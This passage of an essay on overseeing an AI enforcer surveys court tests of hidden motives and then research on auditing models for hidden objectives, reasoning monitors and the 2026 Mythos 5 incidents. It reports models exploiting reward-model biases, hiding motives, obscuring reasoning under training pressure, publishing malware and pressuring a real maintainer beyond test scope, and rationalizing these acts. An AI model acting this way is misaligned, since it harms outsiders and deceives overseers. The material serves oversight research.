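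The other evidence was indirect. Two witnesses said they had heard a special-forces commander say that he had helped transport Merabishvili. An adviser in the prison department told reporters that the removal had happened, and her boss dismissed her the next day, though she later withdrew the statement. Investigators never checked the supposed escorts' phone records or tested whether Merabishvili could identify them. The Court rejected the account of one witness who supported him, a prisoner who claimed to have watched through a gap beside his cell door, because investigators had found no gap. But it concluded that the removal had taken place.

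The Court could reach this conclusion without direct proof partly because it may draw inferences when a government alone holds the evidence and can't properly explain why it is missing. Communities would need the same rule for a keeper's logs, and they should also fix in advance how long the keeper must store them. Georgia apparently had no set storage period for prison video in 2013, so officials could plausibly say that nobody did anything wrong by deleting it.

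### Article 18 and the predominant purpose

The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict many rights for listed purposes. For example, they may detain a suspect to bring him before a court. Under Article 18, they may not use these restrictions "for any purpose other than those for which they have been prescribed". A government can breach Article 18 even if the restriction is otherwise lawful.

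Governments often act for more than one purpose, and before 2017 the Court had not clearly explained how to judge such cases. In *Merabishvili* it held that a government breaches Article 18 only if the hidden purpose was predominant. It distinguished between authorities that act for a permitted purpose while also hoping for some other advantage and authorities that use the permitted purpose as a cover.

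The Court also relaxed its approach to proof. In some earlier cases it had demanded "incontrovertible and direct proof" of a hidden purpose. Vladimir Gusinskiy, a Russian media owner, had such proof because a minister had endorsed a written agreement that linked dropping the charges against him to the sale of his company, but few governments leave such a document. The Court now applies its usual standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, but accepts circumstantial evidence if the inferences from it are strong, clear and consistent. Neither side automatically bears the burden of proof.

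It is much less clear how to tell which purpose was predominant. In the earlier table of five keepers, the one that responds to both conditions intervenes 40 fewer times in 100 without the weapon and 45 fewer times without the fast ships. The ships are its predominant reason by a small margin, which a few more reruns could reverse. The two reasons tie for the keeper that needs both conditions and for the one that intervenes if either condition is present.

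The Court says only that which purpose was predominant depends on all the circumstances, including how reprehensible the hidden purpose is. This confuses how much a purpose influenced the decision with how bad it was. An AI enforcer's mandate should separate those questions and specify which side prevails if the legitimate and hidden purposes had equal influence.

A but-for test would be easier to apply. A London magistrate applied one in 2016 when he refused to extradite a former Georgian defence minister for trial. He thought politics might not have been Georgia's only purpose, but that Georgia would not have made and pursued the requests as it did without a political purpose.

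### A purpose that changed

Merabishvili alleged that the government had detained him to remove him from politics. The Court found the suspicion understandable but not proven. The judge who detained Merabishvili had given bail to his co-accused, who was also prominent in the party. Of 35 former senior officials who faced charges by September 2013, 14 were in detention and 14 were out on bail.

A similar comparison had counted against Georgia in 2014, when a French court refused to extradite the same former defence minister. He and his brother-in-law faced identical charges, and French police had found them together, but Georgia at first requested only the minister's extradition. The only difference between the two men was that the brother-in-law was not in politics. Comparing such a pair is about as close as a court can get to rerunning a decision with one fact changed, and communities could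 look for similar pairs among a keeper's past targets.

Merabishvili also alleged that the authorities had used his detention to get information out of him. The Court saw no sign of this during the first seven months. But it held that when a restriction continues, its main purpose must remain the permitted one throughout, and it found that by 14 December the main purpose had become getting the information. By then the original grounds for detention had weakened, and the authorities badly wanted answers on both subjects. Prosecutors could drop the charges without a judge's approval, so the chief prosecutor could offer to do so in return for answers. The secrecy of the removal and the poor investigation afterwards also suggested that the matter was important to the authorities.

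The principle seems right, whatever one thinks of its use here. Turkey's August 1974 offensive likewise needed its own justification, even if the stated reason for the July landing was sincere. Repeated reviews of a keeper's intervention would help only if they required current evidence. When Merabishvili asked for release again in October 2013, the judge replied that he had shown no new circumstances and that the original decision had already dealt with his arguments.

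### Nine votes to eight

All 17 judges agreed that the arrest was lawful and that, from 25 September at the latest, Georgia no longer had sufficient grounds to keep Merabishvili in custody. They disagreed about whether the purpose of his detention had changed.

In *Case of Merabishvili v. Georgia Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion*, the eight dissenters (Raimondi, Spano and colleagues, 2017) accepted the predominant-purpose test but disagreed with the result. They pointed out that the trial was well under way and that nothing linked the night meeting to any step in it. To free Merabishvili, prosecutors would have had to drop a widely publicized case they had spent months on, along with another in Tbilisi. The dissenters saw no evidence that anyone was considering this. They described the removal as a spontaneous attempt to take advantage of his detention.

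This counterfactual argument is fairly persuasive. If nobody had wanted the information, Merabishvili would probably still have been in prison on 15 December. The evidence that the authorities tried to exploit his detention is stronger than the evidence that they prolonged it for that purpose.

Four of the nine judges in the majority objected to the predominant-purpose test. Judges Yudkivska, Tsotsoria and Vehabović warned that governments could now pursue an illegitimate purpose and avoid a violation by combining it with a legitimate one. They wanted clear political misuse of state power to count automatically as the predominant purpose. Judge Serghides objected that "predominant" does not appear in Article 18 and argued that any hidden purpose should be a breach. So only five of the 17 judges endorsed both the test and the finding that Georgia had violated Article 18.

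Serghides reads the text more naturally, but his rule would have the same weakness as the Cyprus treaty's "sole aim", because almost any intervention would bring a keeper some side benefit, such as learning how a yard works.

The judges in this case also found it easier to fault the detention than the motive behind it. They unanimously agreed that the grounds for detention had run out 80 days before the night removal. If a Georgian court had enforced that standard in September, the chief prosecutor would have had much less to bargain with in December.

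### Navalnyy and Kavala

The Court applied the test again in November 2018, to seven arrests of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2012 and 2014. According to the Council of Europe's *The Grand Chamber delivers judgment on Aleksey Navalnyy’s case* (2018), five arrests had not been necessary in a democratic society and the other two had lacked a legitimate aim. The judges focused on those two when considering hidden purposes, and found that Russia had really aimed to suppress political pluralism. They relied on "converging contextual evidence" that the authorities were treating Navalny more and more severely, as The Moscow Times' *Russia's Arrests of Navalny Were Politically Motivated, European Rights Court Rules* (2018) reported.

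These two arrests were easier to judge than Merabishvili's detention because they had no legitimate aim to weigh against the hidden one. *Navalnyy v. Russia (Eur. Ct. H.R.)* (2019), a commentary on the ruling, finds that the Court was still uncertain how to deal with mixed purposes.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kavala v. Türkiye (No. 2)* (2026) contains a clearer sign of a hidden purpose. Osman Kavala, a businessman and human rights defender, had been in custody since October 2017. On 18 February 2020 a Turkish court acquitted him of trying to overthrow the government and ordered his release, but the authorities detained him again the same day over a different accusation. Three weeks later they also detained him on suspicion of espionage. As in the census case, the justification kept changing while the measure stayed the same. In August 2026 the Court found that the authorities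 had mainly wanted to punish and silence him.

Kavala was still in prison at the time, although the Court had already ruled against Türkiye over his detention in 2019 and 2022.

### A weaker test for security claims

In *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a World Trade Organization panel considered restrictions that Russia had imposed after 2014 on goods travelling from Ukraine across Russia to Central Asia. The main global trade agreement lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests during a war or another "emergency in international relations". Russia argued that only it could interpret this clause and that the panel therefore had nothing to review.

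The panel disagreed. It decided for itself whether there was an emergency and whether Russia had acted during it. It let Russia define its own security interests, but only in good faith, so a state can't relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest. The state has to describe the interest well enough for others to judge whether it is genuine, and the measure must at least be a plausible way to protect it. The panel let Russia decide whether the measure was necessary.

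Russia passed, although it had described its interests only vaguely. The panel required less explanation because the emergency was so close to war.

An honest keeper would rarely fail this standard, but almost every careful pretext would pass it. A keeper that blockaded the shipyard during an armed standoff could pass even if the community had offered to admit inspectors. The phrase "which it considers necessary" should therefore not appear in a keeper's mandate unless the communities are willing to give up the necessity step.

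### When to test the act and when to test the motive

Communities should usually test the act first. They can do this without access to the keeper's internal computations, and an unnecessary seizure harms them even if the keeper meant well. The main risk is that the tribunal misjudges the alternatives. It may decide in hindsight that an inspection would have worked, even though the keeper had good reason to think it would fail. Or it may defer to the keeper because it knows more, and approve an unnecessary seizure.

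A motive test has different errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 interventions have passed all four steps and 10 of them were pretexts. A test that catches 70% of pretexts and wrongly flags 10% of honest interventions would flag 7 pretexts and 9 honest interventions. With a stricter standard of proof, the test might flag only 1 honest intervention, but it might also catch only 3 of the 10 pretexts. Whenever pretexts are uncommon, even a fairly good test will produce many false accusations.

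How much the false accusations matter depends on the remedy. If every finding of pretext meant giving back the yard, using the more sensitive test would mean returning nine yards to communities that the keeper had honestly and justifiably stopped from building weapons. If a finding only meant that the keeper needed outside approval for its next few interventions, a mistake would cause some delay. So the keeper should have to undo an act that fails the test of the act, and should lose some of its freedom to act alone if it fails the test of motive.

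A motive test is most useful when the keeper can choose among targets. Suppose ten yards hold similar weapons, four of them also build fast ships, and the keeper seizes exactly those four. Each seizure might pass the four steps, but a keeper choosing four yards at random would have only a 1 in 210 chance of picking that set. The keeper might have an honest reason, such as that fast ships could deliver the weapons sooner. It should have to state that reason before it chooses, so that the communities can check whether it applies the same rule to the next yard.

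## The 2025 auditing game: looking for a hidden objective inside a model

The judges in the census and Merabishvili cases never learned for certain whether they were right about the motive. Researchers can train a model to have a motive and hide it, then see whether other people can find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such an experiment with the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

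### A model with a known motive

Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers. A second AI, called a reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, which they called biases. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette. They trained the model on AI-written documents that presented all 52 biases as real. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of them and held out the other five.

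At this stage the model readily admitted that it wanted high scores. The researchers therefore also trained it never to admit this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions, which gave the model a reason to hide its motive.

### Why the researchers held out five biases

A model that puts chocolate in omelettes may have learned only a habit, and the same may be true of each of its 47 trained behaviours. The five held-out biases help to distinguish separate habits from a common motive. Nobody had trained the model to exploit these five, and their only link to the other 47 was that, according to the documents, reward models scored them all highly. Separate habits would not explain why the model also exploited biases it had not been trained on. The researchers concluded that it generally did whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

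One objection is that the model was trained on documents describing all 52 biases, and training on descriptions of a behaviour can be enough to instil it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the model from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. After the document training, further training on other biases made the model exploit the held-out ones more often, so the documents are less likely to be the whole explanation.

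They also found that a model trained on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers extended its behaviour to the held-out biases, while one trained only to imitate high-scoring answers did not. Depending on the method, then, training on similar data can give a model either a set of habits or something closer to a motive, and an observer who saw only the behaviours covered in training might not notice the difference. To test a keeper for a grudge against fast ships, the communities would likewise need a situation outside its training in which the grudge and the mandate would lead to different actions.

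### The blind game

The group that trained the model then gave it to four teams of auditors without telling them what was wrong with it. The teams had different levels of access to the model and to a representative sample of its training data. After exploring freely, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and include the full list of biases.

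The auditors tried several approaches:

- They chatted with the model and catalogued its many odd replies.
- They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy.
- They wrote the opening words of a supposedly private note and had the model continue it. Sometimes the continuation revealed that it was taking care not to mention reward models.
- They examined its internal computations with sparse autoencoders, a tool explained below.

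The three teams that succeeded all found the small part of the training data that described the biases. They could then read the list there or ask the model for all its information on the subject. One researcher on the fastest team found those documents in 90 minutes. The fourth team, the only one without access to the training data, failed.

This suggests that auditors need training data, but only one team worked without it. The scoring also favoured teams that had the documents, since listing 52 unrelated quirks from conversation alone would be extremely hard. A team could have guessed the motive correctly and still failed. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared, and notes that a real model's faults may not come with a small set of documents that explains them.

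### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and transforms the list layer by layer. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to several unrelated concepts, and each concept is spread over many numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock:

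x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant list, each d is a fixed pattern, and each f is a non-negative number that measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training pushes the network to reproduce x accurately while keeping nearly all the f values at zero, which is why the network is called sparse. Researchers call the patterns features and label each one by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

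Suppose a model had only three numbers, the pattern for recipes was (1, 0, 1), and the pattern for reward models was (0, 1, 1). The activations (2, 1, 3) would then be two parts recipe and one part reward model. The third number responds to both concepts, so researchers can't tell from it alone which is present, but they can from the decomposition. They can also subtract the reward-model pattern, let the model continue from (2, 0, 2), and see whether it writes something different. Real models have thousands of numbers in each list, and the labels researchers give the patterns are educated guesses.

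### From the chocolate to its cause

When an auditor asked the model why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, it said vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour, without hinting at a reward model.

The researchers then looked at which features were active while the model wrote a chocolate omelette recipe. Most of the expected features were active, such as those for cooking and recipes, but so were features for reward-model biases. The researchers switched the bias features on and off and established that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

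This is the counterfactual test again, but it changes a concept inside the model instead of the facts outside it. None of the court cases came this close to observing a motive directly. If a keeper stopped seizing yards once auditors switched off its feature for fast ships, there would be strong reason to doubt its story about a weapon. The result would still depend on the label being right, since a feature labelled "fast ships" might represent large engines in general, including those of missiles.

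The fastest team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the active features until it found one for reward-model biases. Given the same sentence, an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, found the revealing training documents equally well. This made the team's success less impressive than it first looked, when the researchers thought they had extracted knowledge that the model was hiding.

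The search did fail on the omelette, because a query about a recipe returned only other recipes. So interpretability helped when the auditor started with a strange act and no idea of its cause. The communities would start from the same position after a suspicious intervention. However, Anthropic concluded that the experiment did not show whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

### A replication that resisted questioning

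The hidden objective was harder to uncover through conversation in the 2025 replication. After further training against confession, the Llama model almost never revealed it, even to an AI interrogator that already had this information.

Two tricks that had worked on the original model also stopped working on the replica. The first has the model write the user's next message, because a model trained to hide information when writing as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else. The second has the model complete a text about "the assistant" in the third person. These tricks revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, respectively, but in close to 0% of samples from the replica.

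However, one feature in a sparse autoencoder was active when the model quoted a country's population, added needless decimals, recommended a film or urged people to vote, all of which exploited the biases. The feature was also active on the documents that had taught the model about the biases. Anthropic's researchers had trained their autoencoder on those documents, but Sheshadri and colleagues used an ordinary one, so the method doesn't seem to depend on that training.

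They did not run an auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditor. I have some doubts, because in the model before this training the same feature responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry. An auditor who saw it activate during a film recommendation might well have taken it for noise.

### Success rates on planted behaviours

Auditing one model can't show how well audits work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each given one of 14 planted behaviours and trained not to confess it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Another was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour,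 and one correct guess counted as a success.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that has the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that writes the openings of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
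| Conversation, plus a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Internal tools helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On those models, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. With them, the agent discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1, but with each of three other tools it succeeded in 14 or 15.

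The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. At that rate, ten independent audits would succeed at least once about 92% of the time, but repeated audits are unlikely to be independent, because an agent tends to miss the same behaviour for the same reason each time. Ten audits would also produce 100 guesses, of which at least 90 would probably be wrong.

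All 56 models had something to find, so these rates don't show how often the agent would report a problem in a model that had none. There is some reason to worry about such false alarms, because models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on false leads. False alarms matter about as much as misses to a community deciding whether to accuse its only defender of lying.

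The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily auditors find it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, audited 163 versions of a small Llama model that answered medical questions with a planted bias about patients' sex, age or race. Without internal tools, the auditor did much better on models whose written reasoning named the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. The researchers had trained only the answers, so they had not trained the models to hide the bias in their reasoning. All three internal tools helped find the race bias, but one of them, pushing the model towards honesty, made the age bias harder to find.

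### Behaviours that nobody planted

A keeper's ulterior motive would most likely arise by accident during training. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that examine a model's internals help explain behaviour that arose this way. In one example, Google's model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a simple random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's "max" and "min" parameters, the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

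They gave another AI the original transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular edit like this would change the model's behaviour. They then let it use one of three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in plain language. None of the tools improved its predictions, although tools of the same kinds had helped with planted behaviours.

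Their explanation is that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the text, such as reward models in an omelette recipe. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually already in the text, and the tools show both the cause and the behaviour but rarely connect them. In one analysis, the plain-language tool's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

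The shipyard looks more like the second kind of case. The fast ships are in the scans, so features for fast ships would be active in an honest keeper too. An auditor would learn almost nothing just from finding them active.

The experiment provides less evidence about switching features on and off, because Karvonen and colleagues allowed their tools only to read activations. Altering them would have come close to running the experiment whose result the AI had to predict. Switching features on and off, the method that settled the chocolate question, may therefore still work on natural motives, and the communities could combine it with edited replays like those investigators used on Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. One new risk is that switching off "fast ships" could leave a keeper unable to understand what was in the yard, and it might then hold back out of confusion.

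### When training penalises the stated reason

Developers can try to deal with bad motives earlier, by penalising a model in training whenever its chain of thought contains one. This can work up to a point. OpenAI's paper *CoT Monitoring* reports that mild pressure of this kind produced more capable and better-aligned agents.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During it, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but solutions with the typical signs of a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not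 mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, so the penalty probably caused the change.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while admitted ones fell from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted only admissions would have seen a slight improvement.

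A model may learn to leave information out of its chain of thought even when training penalizes only its final output. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments in which a model was penalized for mentioning in its final output that it had cheated. The model stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning as well. Communities that punished a keeper in training for announcing improper motives could therefore teach it to omit those motives from its private reasoning too.

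Google now avoids using the output of its reasoning monitors as a training signal, according to a passage of its report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Another approach is to teach candour first. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models to acknowledge when a planted hint had influenced their answers, then rewarded them for following other hints to wrong answers. At the end, 6% of responses exploited a hint without saying so, compared with 88% for models that skipped the first step. The models still cheated, but they usually admitted it. It is unclear whether this would work for a keeper, because the researchers knew what the hints were and could check each admission, but nobody can prepare training examples for a motive they haven't thought of.

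Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse, even when nobody has penalised that reasoning, as Howe and Carroll found with a small model. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a larger effect in a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of a related model's violations when it saw only a record of the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not explained why or published the number of cases. The institute notes that models from one family may share blind spots, which is a good reason not to let copies of a keeper audit it.

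### What a keeper's auditors would need

The successful teams in 2025 worked from a representative sample of the model's training data. The communities should secure all of the keeper's training data before it begins work, because a keeper with something to hide could otherwise withhold or lose the revealing part. Auditors would also need a way to confirm that this data produced the keeper. If the keeper kept learning after launch, its later experience would also be training data, and much of that might exist only in its memory.

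Switching features on and off requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Giving the weights to every community would be dangerous, because a community that wanted to build a weapon could practise against its own copy of the keeper until it found a way to escape detection. A small group of inspectors from several communities could hold the weights instead, but the other communities would have to trust them. The inspectors would also need proof that their weights matched those of the keeper in operation, because auditing an honest copy would not reveal that the original had been altered.

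Finally, auditors need to be tested on cases with known answers. The communities could plant ulterior motives in some copies of the keeper, leave others unaltered, and ask auditors to tell them apart. Suppose the auditors found the motive in 11 of 20 altered copies and wrongly accused 4 of 20 unaltered ones. If the communities had thought there was a 10% chance that the real keeper had such a motive, an accusation should raise that to only about 23%. The true figure might be lower, because a motive that arose in training is probably harder to find than a planted one.

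## The Mythos 5 investigations of 2026: changing the facts to test a stated reason

In 2026, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model in which nobody had planted a motive, acted against real outsiders during two tests of its hacking skills. Both times it wrote that the outsiders were only part of a simulation. Investigators later replayed its decisions with changed facts to see whether that was really why it went ahead.

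### Two tests that reached real outsiders

Both tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up computer network and find hidden data. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that this attempt caused no real-world harm.

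The claim that everything was simulated had more support in Anthropic's test, because the model's instructions said it had no internet access. It did have access, because someone had misconfigured the test environment. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access in its own test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of AISI's 43 runs.

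### Anthropic's first account

At first, Anthropic accepted the model's explanation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) said that Claude had believed the registry was part of the simulation. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

The evidence for this belief was mostly what the model had written, and some of that was odd. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern because it didn't recognize the certificates securing its connections, which were genuine, and because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

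In September Anthropic withdrew the claim. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It now blamed biased reasoning, along with recklessness, by which it meant a tendency to keep trying to finish a task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic publicly corrected itself within six weeks. But the communities under a keeper should expect its builders, even honest ones, to make the same mistake in their first account of a suspicious intervention.

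### How a replay works

A language model chooses each step based on the text in its context, which includes its instructions, its earlier reasoning and actions, and the results of those actions. Investigators who have this text can run the counterfactual test by cutting the text off just before a decision, changing a line, and letting the model continue. The model's choices are partly random, so they repeat this many times and count how often it takes the action. Another AI can simulate the results of the model's actions, so the replay doesn't touch the real internet.

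A replay changes only what the model sees near the cut. Everything the model did earlier is still in the text, including any harmful steps, so a replay is better at showing what would stop a model partway through a course of action than what made it start. The invented results may also be unconvincing. Anthropic used other AIs to classify most of the outcomes, so it trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

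Even without edits, replays can correct the impression left by a single run. The July account described it as somewhat reassuring that another model, an internal research prototype that had broken into an outside system, stopped by itself once it recognized a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the prototype backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Likewise, a keeper that spares an innocent yard in one run may seize it in others.

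### The same evidence, with and without the plan

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognize the real internet, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the original run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly described incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and didn't address whether it was real in the other 27%.

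These figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original model only had to mention the subject if it came up. The copies also hadn't seen the instruction saying there was no internet access, and that instruction was a fair reason to suspect a simulation.

But that instruction can't justify the whole difference. Suppose it made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each new result was three times as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. Five independent results would then make the real internet more likely. Results from a very good replica would not be independent, but Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and, once online, never systematically tested whether it was in one.

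The communities could make this comparison before an intervention by giving the raw scans of the shipyard to a copy of the keeper that doesn't know what action is under consideration. If the copy sees an engine part where the keeper sees a warhead, someone should ask what else the keeper knows that would explain the difference.

### What changed the model's words and what changed its actions

Anthropic then replayed Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the software. Some replays included signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details. With these signs, the model said its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11% without them. But it acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time in both cases. At an earlier point in the run, before the model had done anything harmful, these signs also made no clear difference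 to its actions. In one replay it noted that the registry was either real or a very complete simulation, and said it was "proceeding regardless".

If the model had gone ahead because it was confident it was in a simulation, so much added doubt should have made it more cautious. But a model could write that a target *may* be real and still consider a simulation more likely.

Anthropic therefore added a line stating that the model had reached a live host on the public internet, not a replica. The model then never published the software by its original route, but in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. So the model's claim that it was in a simulation did affect its behavior, but apparently as an excuse that it needed and could maintain with very little support.

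This resembles the keeper described earlier that needs both a weapon and fast ships before it acts. In both cases, removing the suspected motive is the more revealing experiment. Here, that motive was probably the pressure to finish the task.

Anthropic reports such an experiment for the research prototype, though not for Mythos 5. The prototype had started looking for other targets after its assigned one shut down. In some replays, Anthropic told it that it could end an impossible task with a single command, without penalty. It then always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When replayed from a later point, where it had been debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time. The pressure to finish seems to have mattered a lot, especially early on.

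### A stated reason that passed the test

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The model openly recognized that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. Anthropic changed each of these facts separately in replays.

| What Anthropic added | How often the model still engaged with the company's systems |
|---|---|
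| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made no difference, as expected, because the model had already accepted that it was. Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, so its stated reason, though careless and wrong, doesn't seem to have been a pretext. Without the replays, the two models would have looked much alike, since both attacked real outsiders and had an explanation.

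### Why a reminder wears off

Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it read, it stopped immediately 90% of the time. This fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, and to 40% after three turns.

Anthropic suspects that this kind of momentum also affected how the model interpreted new evidence. A keeper might work on one intervention for years, so it would be unwise to rely on a single reading of the mandate at the start. The mandate could require the keeper to reread the relevant rule before each serious step and check that it still applies.

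### Asking the model what it thought

Investigators can also interrupt a replay to ask the model a question. Shortly after Mythos 5 first committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged in almost 90% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time it published, around action 1,400, even though the evidence that real systems might be affected had not weakened.

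Such percentages depend heavily on the set-up. When Anthropic asked a similar question at the end of replays from about the same early part of the run, only 10% of the answers acknowledged a possible effect on real systems.

The model also admitted possible harm more often, in 27% of its answers rather than 13%, when Anthropic described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read. This suggests that it held back some of its concern when it expected people to read the answer. The offer of privacy may also have hinted that there was something to confess, and most of the private answers still did not admit possible harm.

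In some cases Anthropic then asked the model why it was continuing if there was a chance of real harm. It backed away from the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%, though it had received no new evidence. A tribunal questioning a keeper should therefore ask for its confidence before telling it what depends on the answer.

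### Looking for doubts inside the model

Anthropic used two interpretability tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. Both work on activations, the model's internal numbers, as did the sparse autoencoders in the 2025 auditing game.

One was a natural language autoencoder. An autoencoder learns to compress something and then rebuild it. This one compresses the activations at one point in the text into a paragraph of ordinary prose describing them, which a person can read. But the descriptions sometimes contain made-up details.

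The other tool, the template lens, starts with a single word, such as "perhaps". It averages the model's activations just before that word across a large body of text, then measures how closely the activations at another point resemble this average. A close match suggests that the model is in a state where it often writes "perhaps", even if it writes something else this time. The tool gives a score for each word but no explanation.

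The template lens and the natural language autoencoder both found slight signs of doubt. While Mythos 5 was describing its environment as simulated, the template lens detected words of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The autoencoder indicated that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model's reasoning had explicitly called it simulated. At one of these, the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, but according to the autoencoder's description, a real one had loaded.

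Anthropic also applied the autoencoder to 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. For 103 of them (4%), the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalization, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing".

Anthropic points out that the phrase has an innocent reading. The model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have continued the task, so the autoencoder may only have been describing the text. Something similar could explain the payment page. The page was real and looked real, and the activations may have represented its appearance without any belief about it, just as an honest keeper's activations would represent the fast ships in its scans.

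As a partial check, Anthropic looked for the same signs of rationalization in answers where the research prototype accepted that its targets were real and chose to stop. It found no reliable ones. But those answers contained no argument for continuing, so the innocent reading also predicts this result. A better check would use a model that argues for continuing on good grounds, for instance because it really is in a simulation. Anthropic calls the evidence from Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own.

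### Sixteen edits that changed only the answers

AISI tested the second incident slightly differently. A long task can produce more text than a model can take in, so the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited this summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code.

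The researchers made up to 16 edits. Some removed details that the model had cited as signs of a simulation. Others added that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorized target, or that the attack would have consequences for real people. The researchers ran 25 replays for each number of edits tested, from none to 16. In separate runs, they asked the model what it thought of the attack.

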